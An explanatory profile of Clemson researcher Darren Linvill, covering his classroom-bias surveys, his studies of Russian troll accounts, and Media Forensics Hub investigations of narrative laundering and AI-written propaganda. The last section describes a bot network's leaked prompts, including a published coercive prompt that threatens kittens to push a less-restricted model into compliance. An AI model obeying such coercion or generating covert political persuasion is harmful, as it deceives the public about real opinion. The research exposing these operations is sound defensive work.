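# Darren Linvill: Clemson communication scholar and co-founder of the Media Forensics Hub

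## Training, Clemson post and first research, 1999 to 2017

Darren Linvill is a professor of communication at Clemson, a public university in South Carolina. He studies deception on social media, especially covert attempts by governments to steer public conversation in other countries. In 2020 he and the economist Patrick Warren founded the university's Media Forensics Hub, a centre for this research. In *Darren Linvill* (2026), a notice of his fellowship, Carnegie Corporation of New York cited his and his Clemson colleagues' expertise in identifying campaigns from Russia, China and Iran, including some aimed at Western elections.

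Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive others. Someone who shares it in good faith is spreading misinformation. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what a public discusses or believes. It can use true information, as when a fake account posts real local news to look trustworthy. In Linvill's work, a troll is an account that a person runs under a false identity, or the person running it, though in everyday speech the word means anyone who provokes others online. A bot is an account run by software, and some bots now write their posts with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

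Linvill came to these subjects in mid-career. For most of his first ten years on the Clemson faculty, he published on higher education, mainly on the dispute over whether professors push their politics on students.

### Education and posts

Clemson University's faculty page, *Darren L Linvill*, lists a BA (1999) and an MA (2002) from Wake Forest University in North Carolina and a PhD from Clemson (2008). The doctorate was in education, according to Charlotte Magazine's *Clemson Profs Unveil Russian Trolls’ Information War, Tweet By Tweet*. Linvill started as a lecturer in 2007, then became an assistant professor and, in 2017, an associate professor, according to Clemson University's expert profile, *Darren Linvill*. He has since become a full professor.

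For eleven years he also directed the communication department's basic courses, including its general education classes in public speaking. He told *Meet a Tiger*, Clemson's series of staff profiles, that 95 per cent of the university's students in that period had taken his tests, and that he had never taken a public speaking class himself.

### Who perceives political bias in the classroom

In the 2000s, conservative critics such as the activist David Horowitz accused American professors of preaching liberal politics and marking down students who disagreed. Legislators in several states proposed "intellectual diversity" bills, which often called for more government oversight of universities or stronger protection of students' rights. Before his main survey papers appeared in 2011, Linvill, then a lecturer, opposed the bills in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, published in The EDU Ledger. He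 feared that teachers under political pressure would avoid contentious subjects and that students would lose the challenges that help them develop. He also argued that a mostly liberal faculty is not in itself evidence of biased teaching.

Linvill studied which students think they see bias and what they do about it. For his doctorate, he interviewed and then surveyed students at a public land-grant university in the Southeast. Students who complained of bias described a narrow range of views in class, a feeling of powerlessness and a need to conform. Conservative students reported more bias than others, though they were not alone in reporting it. The problem looked less widespread than partisan reports had suggested.

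From this material, Linvill and Pamela Havice, who had chaired his doctoral committee, built a questionnaire called the Political Bias in the Classroom Survey. The later version, described in Linvill and Mazer's *Perceived ideological bias in the college classroom and the role of student reflective thinking* (2011), has twelve statements, and students rate their agreement with each from one to six. Six statements form a perceptions scale, on matters such as whether professors present several political views. The other six form a reactions scale, on whether students who disagree with an instructor find it hard to contribute or feel a need to echo the instructor. Because the statements refer to professors in general, the survey is easy to give to large groups, but nobody can trace a high score to a particular classroom and check what happened there.

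Linvill's 2011 article in the journal *College Teaching* paired this survey with the Ego Identity Process Questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on psychologist James Marcia's account of how young people form an identity, which separates exploration (trying out alternatives in politics, religion or work) from commitment (settling on one). Students with higher commitment scores were more likely to perceive bias. Inside Higher Ed, a news site on universities, reported that the sample included 148 women and 123 men and that the pattern extended to some far-left students, who thought they had biased conservative professors.

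The same news report described the committed students as resistant to change, which is somewhat more than the scale measures. A student can reach a firm commitment after much exploration, and a commitment score alone does not distinguish that student from one who never considered an alternative. Many instructors, including Linvill, play devil's advocate, and he thought that students unused to the technique might mistake it for advocacy. He would keep using it but make it obvious. He said the students he had interviewed were sincere, but what they described was "insensitive teaching, not politically biased teaching".

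In their study, Linvill and Joseph Mazer, a colleague in the department, tried to explain the same perceptions by how students reason. In the autumn of 2010 they recruited 187 of the 242 undergraduates in 14 sections of an introductory public speaking course, offering extra credit. The paper does not name the university, but its description fits Clemson, where Linvill directed such courses, so he was very probably surveying students in his own programme.

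They measured reasoning with an online test based on a model by the education researchers Patricia King and Karen Kitchener. In the model's early stages, people assume that every question has one right answer, which authorities know. In the middle stages, they accept uncertainty but connect evidence to conclusions only loosely. In the last stages, they judge claims in context and stay ready to revise their judgments. The test presents three controversies without a definite solution (global warming and federal debt are published examples of the type), each with ten statements that reflect different stages. Students rate the statements and then rank the three closest to their own thinking, and the ranking gives a score from two to seven. A few statements are meaningless strings of academic vocabulary, included to catch people who choose whatever sounds sophisticated.

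Students who scored lower on the test tended to perceive more bias, but the link was weak. The raw correlation was −0.19, so differences in reflective thinking account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in perceived bias. In the full statistical model, which corrects for measurement error, the coefficient was −0.24. Perceiving bias and reacting to it were much more closely related, with a coefficient of 0.79, as one might expect since both were measured by the same questionnaire. The average score on the perceptions scale was 2.86, below the midpoint of 3.5, so the typical student in the sample did not think professors were biased.

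The reasoning test also performed poorly. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's items measure the same thing, was 0.473. Earlier samples had reached the low to mid 0.70s, and researchers usually want about 0.7. Linvill and Mazer reported this openly. They argued that their statistical method compensates for it, and that an unreliable test tends to obscure a real relationship rather than create a false one. That is fair for random error, but it leaves some doubt about what the test measured in these students. I think ideology is a bigger gap in the design.

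[Correction: the last sentence above should read "A bigger gap in the design is ideology."]

The two researchers recorded each student's politics but left it out of the model, although Linvill's earlier work with Havice had found that conservative students perceive more bias. They also wrote that low scores "lead to" perceptions of bias, but this is their interpretation of a correlation, since the students answered all the questions at one time.

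Linvill next worked with Will Grant, who teaches science communication at the Australian National University, to survey 232 undergraduates at two institutions, one American and one Australian. According to Inside Higher Ed, students high in academic entitlement agreed, for instance, that the professor is responsible for making it easy for them to succeed, while students high in grade orientation cared more about marks than about learning. In *The role of student academic beliefs in perceptions of instructor ideological bias*, Linvill and Grant (2017) reported that both traits predicted perceiving instructors as biased, but only grade orientation predicted responding to perceived bias by keeping quiet or feigning agreement. Their article for a wider audience, *Are you forcing your political views on your students?* (2016), blurs that difference by describing both kinds of student as more likely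 to react.

Glenn Ricketts criticised the identity study in *Professorial Bias*, a response written for the National Association of Scholars, which has long objected to what it regards as the politicisation of American campuses. He called a sample from a single state university far too slim for such a contested subject. He agreed that some students dislike having their ideas challenged, but doubted that supporters of same-sex marriage or public health care are challenged nearly as much as evangelical Christians and free marketeers are. He concluded that perceptions of bias reflect a good deal more than students' stubbornness.

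The objection is reasonable, because a link between a student's trait and a perception of bias doesn't show whether the bias is real. Students with firm convictions may imagine bias, or may be quicker to notice bias that is there. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare the students' answers with an independent record of the teaching, such as coded recordings of classes. Ricketts had no such record either, and conceded that measuring bias with any precision may be impossible.

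Linvill mostly stays within this limit in his own writing. Linvill and Mazer state that some instructors certainly break ethical standards. Linvill told Inside Higher Ed that the findings of his study with Grant do not indicate whether bias exists in classrooms. He discussed the subject most fully in *The Bias Fallacy*, an essay for the American Association of University Professors in which he answered a 2012 report by the National Association of Scholars on the University of California. He wrote that he had to "search diligently" for students with stories of bias, that the stories concerned conservative as well as liberal instructors, and that students remembered them because they were unusual. Such accounts, including those from his own interviews, are little evidence of how common the experience is.

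The essay is less even-handed about the burden of proof. Linvill faulted the association's report for showing only correlation, a weakness his own surveys share, and argued that those who want to change institutions must prove their case. That is a reasonable argument about policy, but it does not establish that the classrooms are fair. For that he relied on other people's research, notably a four-year study of 4,000 undergraduates in which conservative students earned the same grades as liberal ones in most subjects. His remedy was to teach argumentation and civics, so that students learn to tell a disagreement from an attack.

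### Twitter and the Social Media Listening Center

According to Clemson, Linvill began researching social media in 2010. His first substantial study from this work was still about universities, but it analyzed messages instead of using questionnaires. *Colleges’ and universities’ use of Twitter* (Linvill, McGee and Hicks, 2012) examined 1,130 tweets from 113 institutions. It used content analysis, in which researchers fix a set of categories and then judge every message against them.

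The categories came from the public relations scholars Michael Kent and Maureen Taylor, who had set out principles for using the web for dialogue with the public, such as giving people a way to ask questions and get answers. For each tweet, the coders recorded whether it met each principle and why. They found that the institutions were not using Twitter for dialogue and treated it mainly as a news feed for a general audience. Coding tweets in this way cannot show what readers thought of them.

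In the same year Clemson acquired a laboratory for collecting such messages on a much larger scale. The idea came from Jim Bottum, the university's chief information officer, who toured Dell's social media command centre in January 2011. Clemson ran a trial with student researchers that November and opened the laboratory in time for the spring semester, according to Dell's white paper *Clemson Social Media*. The university held the formal ceremony on 23 February 2012 (*Clemson's Social Media Listening Center is Open for Business!*, 2012). The room had six 42-inch monitors, according to Network Computing's *Clemson University CIO Champions Social Listening* (2012), and followed Dell's own design.

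The centre's software, Radian6, was a commercial product of the kind companies use to follow what customers write about them. A later Salesforce program, Social Studio, replaced it. Clemson University's *The Scholar's Field Guide to Clemson University* says that program captured more than 650 million sources, including Facebook, Twitter, blogs and mainstream news outlets. Users could search for a keyword across platforms, see when mentions peaked and follow chains of retweets, with a depth that Charlotte Magazine called almost unheard of at a university. Mazer, who by 2018 chaired the communication department, told the magazine that opening the tools to staff and students was a risk, "because we did not know the future of social media". The centre still operates and has used software from another company, Sprinklr, since June 2021.

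Linvill has said that he and Warren used the Listening Center to download the tweets of known Russian accounts. That link between this period and his later work is documented, while the following ones are inferred. Sorting tweets by hand into categories was practice for sorting troll accounts, and the surveys gave him experience in measuring how people judge a source, which his later experiments also required. His interest in partisanship also seems to have continued. Clemson University's arts and humanities page, *Darren L Linvill*, describes his subject as disinformation and its influence on civil discourse "(in and out of the classroom)".

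## Analysing Russian troll accounts with Patrick Warren, 2017 to 2021

In November 2017 the Democratic members of the House Intelligence Committee put a list of 2,752 Twitter accounts into the Congressional record. Twitter had linked them to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Saint Petersburg company whose staff ran fake American accounts before and after the 2016 presidential election. During the next semester break, Linvill and Patrick Warren were playing the board game Pandemic with colleagues when they began discussing what they might do with the list. Linvill told Charlotte Magazine that he "fully expected nothing to come of it."

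Warren has a doctorate in economics from MIT and studies how organisations work, including companies, bureaucracies, political parties and armies. He chose the field because he wanted to understand why the US government's response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had gone so badly. An economist with this background would see the IRA as a workplace whose managers had to divide limited staff hours among different types of account. Linvill had experience in sorting messages by content. In the Technology Policy Institute's 2018 podcast interview *How Russian Twitter Trolls Influence Society and Elections with Patrick Warren*, Warren said that Linvill had done most of the reading.

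### Recovering the tweets

Twitter had suspended the accounts, which removed their tweets from the site. Other people had recovered a small fraction from web archives. Clemson's Listening Center had a better source in its software, Social Studio, which copied public tweets soon after they were posted and kept them even if Twitter later suspended the account.

Linvill and Warren could not reliably retrieve the copies by searching for a suspended account as the source of a tweet. Instead, they explain in *Troll Factories*, a working paper from July 2018, they searched for the phrase "tweet from" followed by the account's name. This also returned tweets from accounts with similar names. A search for the IRA's @Brooooke, for example, returned ten unrelated accounts, including @_Brooooke_ and @_Brooooke_X_. They had to find and delete 17,980 tweets from such unrelated accounts.

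By then the committee had released a longer list, of 3,841 accounts. Linvill and Warren dropped 1,034 that had not tweeted in their study period, 1,472 that tweeted mainly in Russian or another foreign language, and 24 that did not seem to be doing the IRA's political work. Of those 24, six advertised things like diets, payday loans and essay-writing services, and 18 looked like ordinary people. That left 1,311 English-language accounts, which had posted 1,875,029 tweets from 19 June 2015 to the end of 2017. The period started on 19 June because the software could not search any earlier at the time, not because Donald Trump had announced his candidacy three days before.

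On 31 July 2018 the news site FiveThirtyEight released a larger set of Linvill and Warren's data, with 2,973,371 tweets from 2,848 accounts. It covers a longer period than the first count and includes the foreign-language accounts. New (2018) described it in *Compiling Russian Troll Tweets* as the largest collection on Russian trolls to that date. Each tweet came with its time, the account's follower count and whether it was a retweet.

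Linvill and Warren's search missed some of an account's tweets, though they had written that it yielded all of them. Twitter published its own archive that October, with more than nine million IRA tweets in all languages. When the two researchers compared the records for June 2015 to October 2016, they could match a little over 70 per cent of Twitter's tweets to Social Studio's, rising to 80 per cent during 2016. Some tweets were unmatched because the software had missed them, and others because accounts had changed their names. Gaps of that size should make little difference to judging what type an account was, but they make the daily totals less exact.

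The researchers also had to trust Twitter on which accounts belonged to the IRA. The company said little about its methods, and it made mistakes. Linvill and Warren helped journalists find four real people on the November 2017 list who had nothing to do with the agency. The later list did not include them.

### Five types of account

Linvill had taken his categories from existing theory in his earlier study of university tweets, but this time he and Warren read the accounts first and derived the categories from them. They looked at each account's name, hashtags and cultural references, the candidates and causes it supported, and the pages it linked to. Near the end, they brought in an outsider who knew the subject to play devil's advocate. They assigned a type to each account as a whole, although Charlotte Magazine reported that they coded the tweets one by one.

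They could not place 178 accounts, most of which had tweeted only a handful of times. The other 1,133 fell into five types.

| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | @AmelieBaldwin |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | @Blacktivists |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | @OnlineMemphis |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | @LoraGreeen |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | @RitterTra |

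To check the coding, each researcher separately classified the same 50 accounts. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and reaches 1 when coders agree completely, was 0.92. They disagreed only about accounts with very few tweets. The high score shows that they applied the categories consistently, but they had also invented those categories, and other researchers might have divided the accounts differently. *Asymmetric Flooding as a Tool for Foreign Influence on Social Media*, a later study of Twitter's own archive, provided some independent support. It examined which users the trolls mentioned and found clusters that supported the division into left and right.

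The Right Trolls posed as populist, anti-immigrant Americans, often using a picture of an attractive young woman. After Trump's nomination they all supported him. They rarely mentioned traditional Republican subjects such as taxes and abortion, and they often attacked moderate Republicans. Left Trolls wrote mostly about race, and many imitated Black Lives Matter activists. In May 2016, @Blacktivists wrote, "Never trust a cop". Left Trolls praised Bernie Sanders and attacked Hillary Clinton, so both groups' targets included the centre of their own supposed party.

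News Feeds puzzled the researchers more. These accounts took the names of American cities and regions and passed on real local headlines, such as one about a Kansas sheriff getting calls about the welfare of some horses. In a preliminary check, Warren found the word "shooting" in about 3 per cent of the headlines from a fake Baltimore account, compared with 1.5 per cent in the outlets it copied. He wasn't sure whether to call that a big difference. A few of these accounts covered world news instead, often from a pro-Russian angle.

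Hashtag Gamers played a popular Twitter word game in which someone posts a phrase as a hashtag and others complete the joke. Much of their output was harmless, but @LoraGreeen answered #WasteAMillionIn3Words with "Donate to #Hillary". The Fearmongers spread one story, invented by the IRA, that Walmart was selling salmonella-contaminated turkeys for Thanksgiving 2015. According to Warren, nobody took up the story, and the agency moved on to pushing claims that were already circulating. He saw little wholly invented news in the rest of the data.

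### The factory argument

Linvill and Warren argued that the IRA worked like a factory. It built accounts to a few standard patterns, used each pattern for a particular job and, when Twitter banned accounts, replaced them with others of the same kind. Warren said one employee might operate several types of account.

The evidence is mainly in the timing of the tweets. News Feeds together posted about 613 tweets a day, at a fairly steady rate. Right Trolls averaged 716, but with a standard deviation of 1,347, as quiet days alternated with large bursts. Before the last presidential debate in October 2016, Hashtag Gamers were busy posting jokes under #RejectedDebateTopics while the other types did little. During one week in September, the staff seemed to work on one type at a time, switching from Hashtag Gamers to Right Trolls on the 12th and from Right Trolls to Hashtag Gamers on the 14th. A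 statistical test ruled out a single pattern of activity behind the daily totals for the four main types.

That test shows that the types differed, but not why the managers wanted them to. Linvill and Warren acknowledged that they could only speculate about strategy without knowing the agency's goals. The clearest example is 6 October 2016, the busiest day in the record, when trolls, more of them left than right, tweeted heavily for at least 14 hours. The next evening WikiLeaks began to publish emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. Warren thought that the IRA knew the release was coming and wanted to stir up Sanders supporters who already distrusted Clinton. The timing is suggestive, but that day also began a change in the trolls' behaviour that lasted until the following May. The burst could also be explained by a plan for the final month before the election,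 made without knowledge of the leak.

*Political Communication* published the finished article, *Troll Factories*, in February 2020. Linvill and Warren (2020) kept the five types and the factory argument, and extended the period studied to September 2009 through June 2018. The types' behaviour is described as "radically different" in the working paper's abstract and as "different" in the published one.

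### What the trolls posted and who answered

The next study classified single tweets rather than accounts. Brandon Boatwright, then at the University of Tennessee, and Will Grant, Linvill's co-author on classroom bias, joined Linvill and Warren for it. Linvill, Boatwright and colleagues (2019), in *THE RUSSIANS ARE HACKING MY BRAIN!*, sampled the trolls' tweets from the month before the 2016 election and sorted them by purpose into seven categories. Four covered attacks on and support for the left and the right, and two covered attacks on the media and on civil institutions. The seventh, camouflage, covered tweets that maintained the trolls' false identities, and it was the largest, at 52.6 per cent of the sample. Attacks on the left made up 12 per cent and support for the right 7 per cent.

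Appearances mattered because the trolls wanted real people to join them. Warren had suggested in his podcast interview that the IRA cared less about what it said itself than about making certain real people central to the conversation. This would work only if the trolls picked people who made the left and the right look more extreme, and if the trolls' attention made those people more active.

Linvill and Warren's *Engaging with others* (2020), in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, mostly tests the choice of people. The two used Twitter's archive to follow how the trolls dealt with accounts outside the IRA, and found three phases:

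- New trolls introduced themselves by replying to prominent users. Over a Left or Right Troll's first 1,000 tweets, the share of such replies fell from about 15 per cent to under 5.
- They then built a following with a roughly equal mix of their own tweets and retweets of outsiders.
- In September and October 2016 the Left and Right Trolls moved to amplification. More than 90 per cent of their output was now retweets of outsiders, and many kept this up until they stopped tweeting in May 2017.

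In that last phase the trolls retweeted more than 100,000 different accounts, mostly small ones that shared the troll's supposed politics. For comparison, Linvill and Warren randomly sampled 200,000 retweets that mentioned Trump or Clinton in the first week of October 2016. The accounts behind those retweets had more followers and were more likely to be verified. However, the follower counts date from January 2019 and leave out accounts that had closed by then, including 13 per cent of those the trolls had retweeted. The study also didn't test whether a retweet from a troll made anyone more active, which was half of Warren's idea.

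In *Talking to Trolls*, Linvill, Warren and Amanda Moore (2021), the associate director of the Listening Center, studied how other users responded to IRA accounts. They collected about 210,000 tweets, posted between 8 October and 10 November 2016, that replied to, quoted or named these accounts. They took a random 5,000 and judged whether each supported or attacked the troll's views. Of the 4,489 they could classify, 3,459 were supportive, or 77 per cent (the article prints 76.1), and 614 were attacks.

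They then trained a statistical model on 4,000 of these judgements, tested it on the other 1,000 and used it to estimate support across the whole collection. The average probability that a tweet was supportive was 0.70 for Right Trolls and 0.67 for Left Trolls, compared with 0.68 for ordinary political tweets from the same month that mentioned another user. The trolls had succeeded in blending in, drawing about as much support as other people who talked about politics on Twitter.

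These results depend heavily on one account, @TEN_GOP, which posed as the unofficial voice of the Tennessee Republican Party and drew 130,476 of the mentions, more than three-fifths of the total. The link between support and growth was clearest for Right Trolls. On days when the replies to a Right Troll were unusually friendly, it got about 40 per cent more retweets than on its unfriendly days and gained followers somewhat faster. Left Trolls showed no reliable link. Linvill and colleagues warned that these findings do not establish causation, since something the troll did that day could have produced both the friendly replies and the retweets.

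### The question of votes

All these studies are based on archived posts, which are good evidence of the agency's tactics, how it divided its labour and when it acted. The posts don't show what readers believed before and after seeing a tweet, or whether those readers voted.

When the Technology Policy Institute's interviewer asked Warren whether the Russian operation had had its intended effect, he answered, "We have no such evidence." As an economist, he would want to compare people the trolls had reached with similar people they had not. He could not see how to find the second group on Twitter, because a user who never encountered a troll might still have read posts by someone who had. He and Linvill also told Charlotte Magazine that their data could not prove that the operation won Trump the presidency, and that they had examined only Twitter. Other researchers have since used different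 methods to look for effects on attitudes and votes.

They were less careful at other times. During the 2018 Senate fight over Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, Linvill told the magazine that "with the Russians' help, we're fighting just a little bit harder". That is a claim about the Russians' effect, and nothing in the archive supports it. In an essay for *Rolling Stone* in November 2019, Warren and Linvill wrote that their research had shown how Russia used social media to build support for Trump and lower turnout for Clinton. This fits the tweets well as a description of the IRA's aims, but a reader could easily take it to mean that turnout fell.

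### Journalists, the Senate and new accounts

The public release let reporters look for their own stories. BuzzFeed News used the data in *Russian Trolls Swarmed The Charlottesville March* (2018) to study how the trolls reacted to the violence at the far-right rally in Virginia in August 2017. The Portland Press Herald in Maine searched for local politicians and found 261 tweets aimed at Senator Susan Collins, a moderate Republican who had voted against repealing the Affordable Care Act. Nearly 200 dated from August 2017, and almost all came from Right Trolls. In one day the trolls sent more than 90 slight variations on a message promising "VERY BAD NEWS" for the senator. Reporters also asked Linvill and Warren to run searches in Social Studio.

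Collins sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which questioned Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, on 5 September 2018. She told him that she had learned "not from Twitter but from Clemson University" that she was a target. According to her office's account of the hearing, *Senator Collins Questions Twitter, Facebook Executives on Response to Foreign influence Operations*, she said that 279 tweets had targeted her and had gone to as many as 363,000 followers, though far fewer people may have read them. She asked why Twitter did not notify people in her position, and Dorsey agreed that it was "unacceptable".

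By that autumn Linvill and Warren were also following live accounts that were not on any list. In their *Rolling Stone* essay they described one, @IamTyraJackson, which was a few months old in August 2019 when its tweet about a retired football player who builds houses for single mothers drew almost 290,000 likes. They believed that the IRA's successors ran the account and were using kind stories to gain followers for divisive messages later. They wrote that professional trolls go online looking for "new best friends". Twitter had said who was behind the older accounts, but for this one Linvill and Warren relied on similarities in behaviour. A year earlier, when they were tracking about 20 other suspected accounts, Warren had conceded that proof would require internet traffic records they could not get.

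## The Media Forensics Hub and its investigations, 2020 to 2026

Linvill and Warren built their early studies on lists of accounts that Twitter had already identified. At the Media Forensics Hub, which they launched in May 2020, they mostly had to find the accounts themselves. The Hub is part of Clemson's Watt Family Innovation Center and started with sponsorship from the South Carolina Research Authority, which the state chartered to support new technology. In 2022 the Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, gave the Hub $3.8 million, and Clemson matched the grant, for a total of $7.6 million over four years. The money paid for four more faculty members, in psychology, communication, marketing and computer science, according to the Media Forensics Hub's *The Hub at Clemson University*. It also covered postdoctoral researchers, graduate assistants and equipment.

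Warren is co-director. Carl Ehrett and Hudson Smith bring technical skills that neither founder had. Ehrett runs applied machine learning in the university's research computing group, and Smith, a former atomic physicist, now works on deep learning. Morgan Wack, a political scientist, was one of the first people hired with the Knight money and later moved to the University of Zurich. Ella Murray came to the Hub as an undergraduate, graduated in May 2025 and is first author on the Hub's three 2026 reports.

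Murray had taken the Hub's investigation class, which runs every semester. Students learn open-source methods, which use publicly available information to check material, and publish their findings as a team. In October 2020 they examined a tweet with a photograph of a burning liquor store, supposedly in Arizona, and used an image search to trace the picture to the George Floyd riots in Minnesota. A month later they investigated a video of a Nigerian parade for Donald Trump, which Trump had retweeted and many commenters thought was fake. The parade was real, but the students found what looked like an inauthentic connection between the church behind it and two other organisations. The Hub's *Creative Inquiry* page lists a dozen such reports, on subjects including cryptocurrency fraud and rival Indian and Pakistani propaganda about Kashmir.

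### How an investigation works

An investigation often starts with one account that looks suspicious. The burning-store tweet came from @ZIENAAB_313, and the students noticed that the accounts liking and sharing it were similar in form and rhetoric. Investigators then search for other accounts that share traits such as creation dates, stock phrases, stolen portraits, posting times and the software used to post. Clemson's Social Media Listening Center lets them do this across millions of posts.

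The Media Forensics Hub uses statistics in some of its searches. For a study of posts about AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, the Hub and Queensland University of Technology mapped who interacted with whom and tested for improbable patterns of activity (Media Forensics Hub, 2023). Linvill has said that the team also uses AI to spot coordination.

The Hub's investigators need signs that suspicious accounts have a common operator, and then separate evidence of who that operator is. Shared opinions are not enough evidence. The Hub warns people who send in suspicious accounts that the vast majority of accounts are genuine, and that real people can post obsessively or repeat Russian, Chinese or Iranian propaganda. After an investigation, the Hub publishes a report, often with a news organisation such as CNN or ProPublica, or passes the accounts to the platform.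 Clemson University credits Linvill and Warren with helping Twitter and Facebook suspend hundreds of accounts. In 2020 the two also worked with the Commission on Presidential Debates to monitor social media conversation around that year's debates.

### DC Weekly and the yachts

The Hub's best-known case is DC Weekly, a news site that posed as a Washington paper more than 20 years old. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) described how the site passed invented stories about Ukraine to American readers. Linvill and Warren called this narrative laundering, which means hiding the origin of a false story by moving it through a series of other sources. The title refers to a 1980s KGB campaign that accused the United States of creating the AIDS virus. The KGB planted a letter making the claim in a Soviet-founded Indian newspaper, then cited the newspaper as the source.

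The term "narrative laundering" and its three stages come from money laundering. Linvill and Warren took the stages from earlier researchers. Their main example was a false story that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. A later story, about yachts, reached further into American politics.

**Placement** is the first appearance of the lie. In November 2023, a YouTube channel under the name Shahzad Nasir posted its only video. In the video, a supposed researcher claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had secretly bought two yachts, Lucky Me for $25 million and My Legacy for $50 million, using the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir as buyers.

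**Layering** distances the story from its source. A site called The Islander carried the claim on 21 November, followed by Senenews in Senegal on the 23rd and DC Weekly on the 24th. Someone who came across the story on X could now see it credited to a news outlet instead of an unknown man on YouTube.

**Integration** comes when real people and credible sources take up the story. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene did so on X, calling aid to Ukraine "the most corrupt foreign war money scheme" in American history. The historian Timothy Snyder (2024) told a House committee that Senator J.D. Vance had also used the yachts to justify opposing aid. BBC journalists, who examined DC Weekly's articles along with the Clemson researchers, reported in December that the yachts were still for sale. The sale documents were forgeries, according to the news site USM's summary of the BBC's findings.

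DC Weekly fits this scheme awkwardly. Linvill and Warren define integration as endorsement by "more credible and genuine sources", yet they treat publication on DC Weekly, a fake outlet, as a new form of it. By their own definition, the site belongs with layering, and the integration came from Greene, Vance and thousands of ordinary users. The report's point about cost is more useful. The KGB had to found a newspaper and keep it going for years, while DC Weekly needed a domain, a website template and other people's articles.

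Linvill and Warren found at least eleven invented stories on the site, besides the one about Cartier, between August and December 2023. They included a claim that Prince Andrew had abused children in Ukraine and another that Ukraine had armed Hamas. Each began with a video of a supposed witness on a newly active account, then appeared on African, Arabic or other small news sites, and then on DC Weekly. The repeated route is good evidence of a single operation, because unconnected hoaxers would be unlikely to all choose the same obscure Washington site.

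None of the site's seventeen journalists appeared to exist, and "Jessica Devlin", its senior political correspondent, had the face of the author Judy Batalion. From 20 September 2023, the site published more than a hundred Fox News stories a day that a language model had rewritten. Fewer than 1 per cent of them still contained part of the model's instructions. In one, this text described the article as critical of American support for Ukraine, and in others it mentioned a "cynical tone".

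Technical records tied DC Weekly to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. When the site relaunched in 2021, it shared an internet address with Dougan's personal website and several of his other ventures. An early registration record listed the owner as "Mark Dugan". Linvill and Warren credit Kyle Ehmke, a security researcher, with also noticing these connections. Dougan told the BBC that he had sold the site and did not remember the buyer.

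The evidence of Russian state involvement was weaker. Linvill and Warren wrote of "likely links to the Russian government", citing repeated connections with known propagandists and official Russian sources, and the woman in the Cartier video, whom the Italian news site Open had traced to Saint Petersburg. They also acknowledged that nobody could confidently measure how much DC Weekly itself had helped any story spread. Linvill was bolder in an interview with Clemson News for *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*, calling the site "beta testing for the future of disinformation".

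### Who runs Storm-1516

Microsoft's threat analysts later gave the operation its usual name, Storm-1516. In October 2024 the Hub's students published *Writers of the Storm*, which linked the operation to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group set up in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had also founded the Internet Research Agency. The students argued that the operation and the foundation behaved too similarly for coincidence or shared aims to explain.

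A French government agency, Viginum, reached similar conclusions in May 2025. Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025) summarises its findings. Viginum held Dougan responsible for a network of more than 290 fake news sites and found that influencers connected to the foundation almost always amplified the operation's stories. According to documents the Washington Post had obtained from a European intelligence service, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had financed and coordinated the operation from the start. Viginum could not confirm that he or his unit was directly involved. The evidence for Dougan's involvement is therefore strong, and the evidence for the foundation's is nearly as strong, but the evidence for the GRU's role depends on leaked documents.

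Linvill and Warren also changed their view of @MyLordBebo, a popular account on X. In 2023 they described it as a target that had received the Cartier story from a fake user and posted it the next day. By February 2025 they believed that the person behind the account belonged to the foundation's network. In *Ukraine*, Linvill and Warren (2025) named it as one of two accounts that had launched a video of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin in a Trump T-shirt. The video had first passed through a Discord channel, a fake Telegram channel, a separatist politician's account and a Russian state media page. Twenty-six minutes after @MyLordBebo posted it, a bigger account picked it up, and 12.4 million people saw it within about a day.

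They presented this as a change in Russian method, from inventing people to recruiting real ones. It also makes attribution harder, because a fake account exists only to serve its operator, while an influencer may share a false story for money, out of conviction or for attention. Viginum reported one clear case of payment, in which the owner of an X account admitted taking $100 to post a video about Haitians voting illegally.

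### Digital Yard Signs

In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that used large language models to write political replies. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024. They had European-sounding names and profile pictures of Trump, crosses, soldiers or families, and some had short biographies such as "Girl Mom :)". They only replied to other people's posts and did not respond if someone answered. Many of their replies were about sport, which Linvill and Warren took to be camouflage.

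The network supported Trump against Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris. It attacked the Democratic senators Bob Casey, Jon Tester, Sherrod Brown and Tammy Baldwin. In Republican primaries, it backed Frank LaRose for the Senate in Ohio and Blake Masters for the House in Arizona, both of whom lost. It also opposed a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and defended North Carolina's voter identification law. The accounts mostly gave opinions and seldom stated outright falsehoods, but they created the false impression that hundreds of people held those opinions.

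Prompt leaks, in which a model's instructions end up in its output, showed how the network worked. In May 2024 a reply to Senator Brown described its writer as "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". From June, posts mentioned Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions on what it will write. Some also mentioned saving kittens, which Linvill and Warren traced to a prompt that Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published on his blog. The prompt promises the model a $2,000 tip whenever it obeys and threatens to kill a kitten whenever it refuses. This identifies the software with near certainty but reveals little about the operator, since anyone could have copied the prompt.

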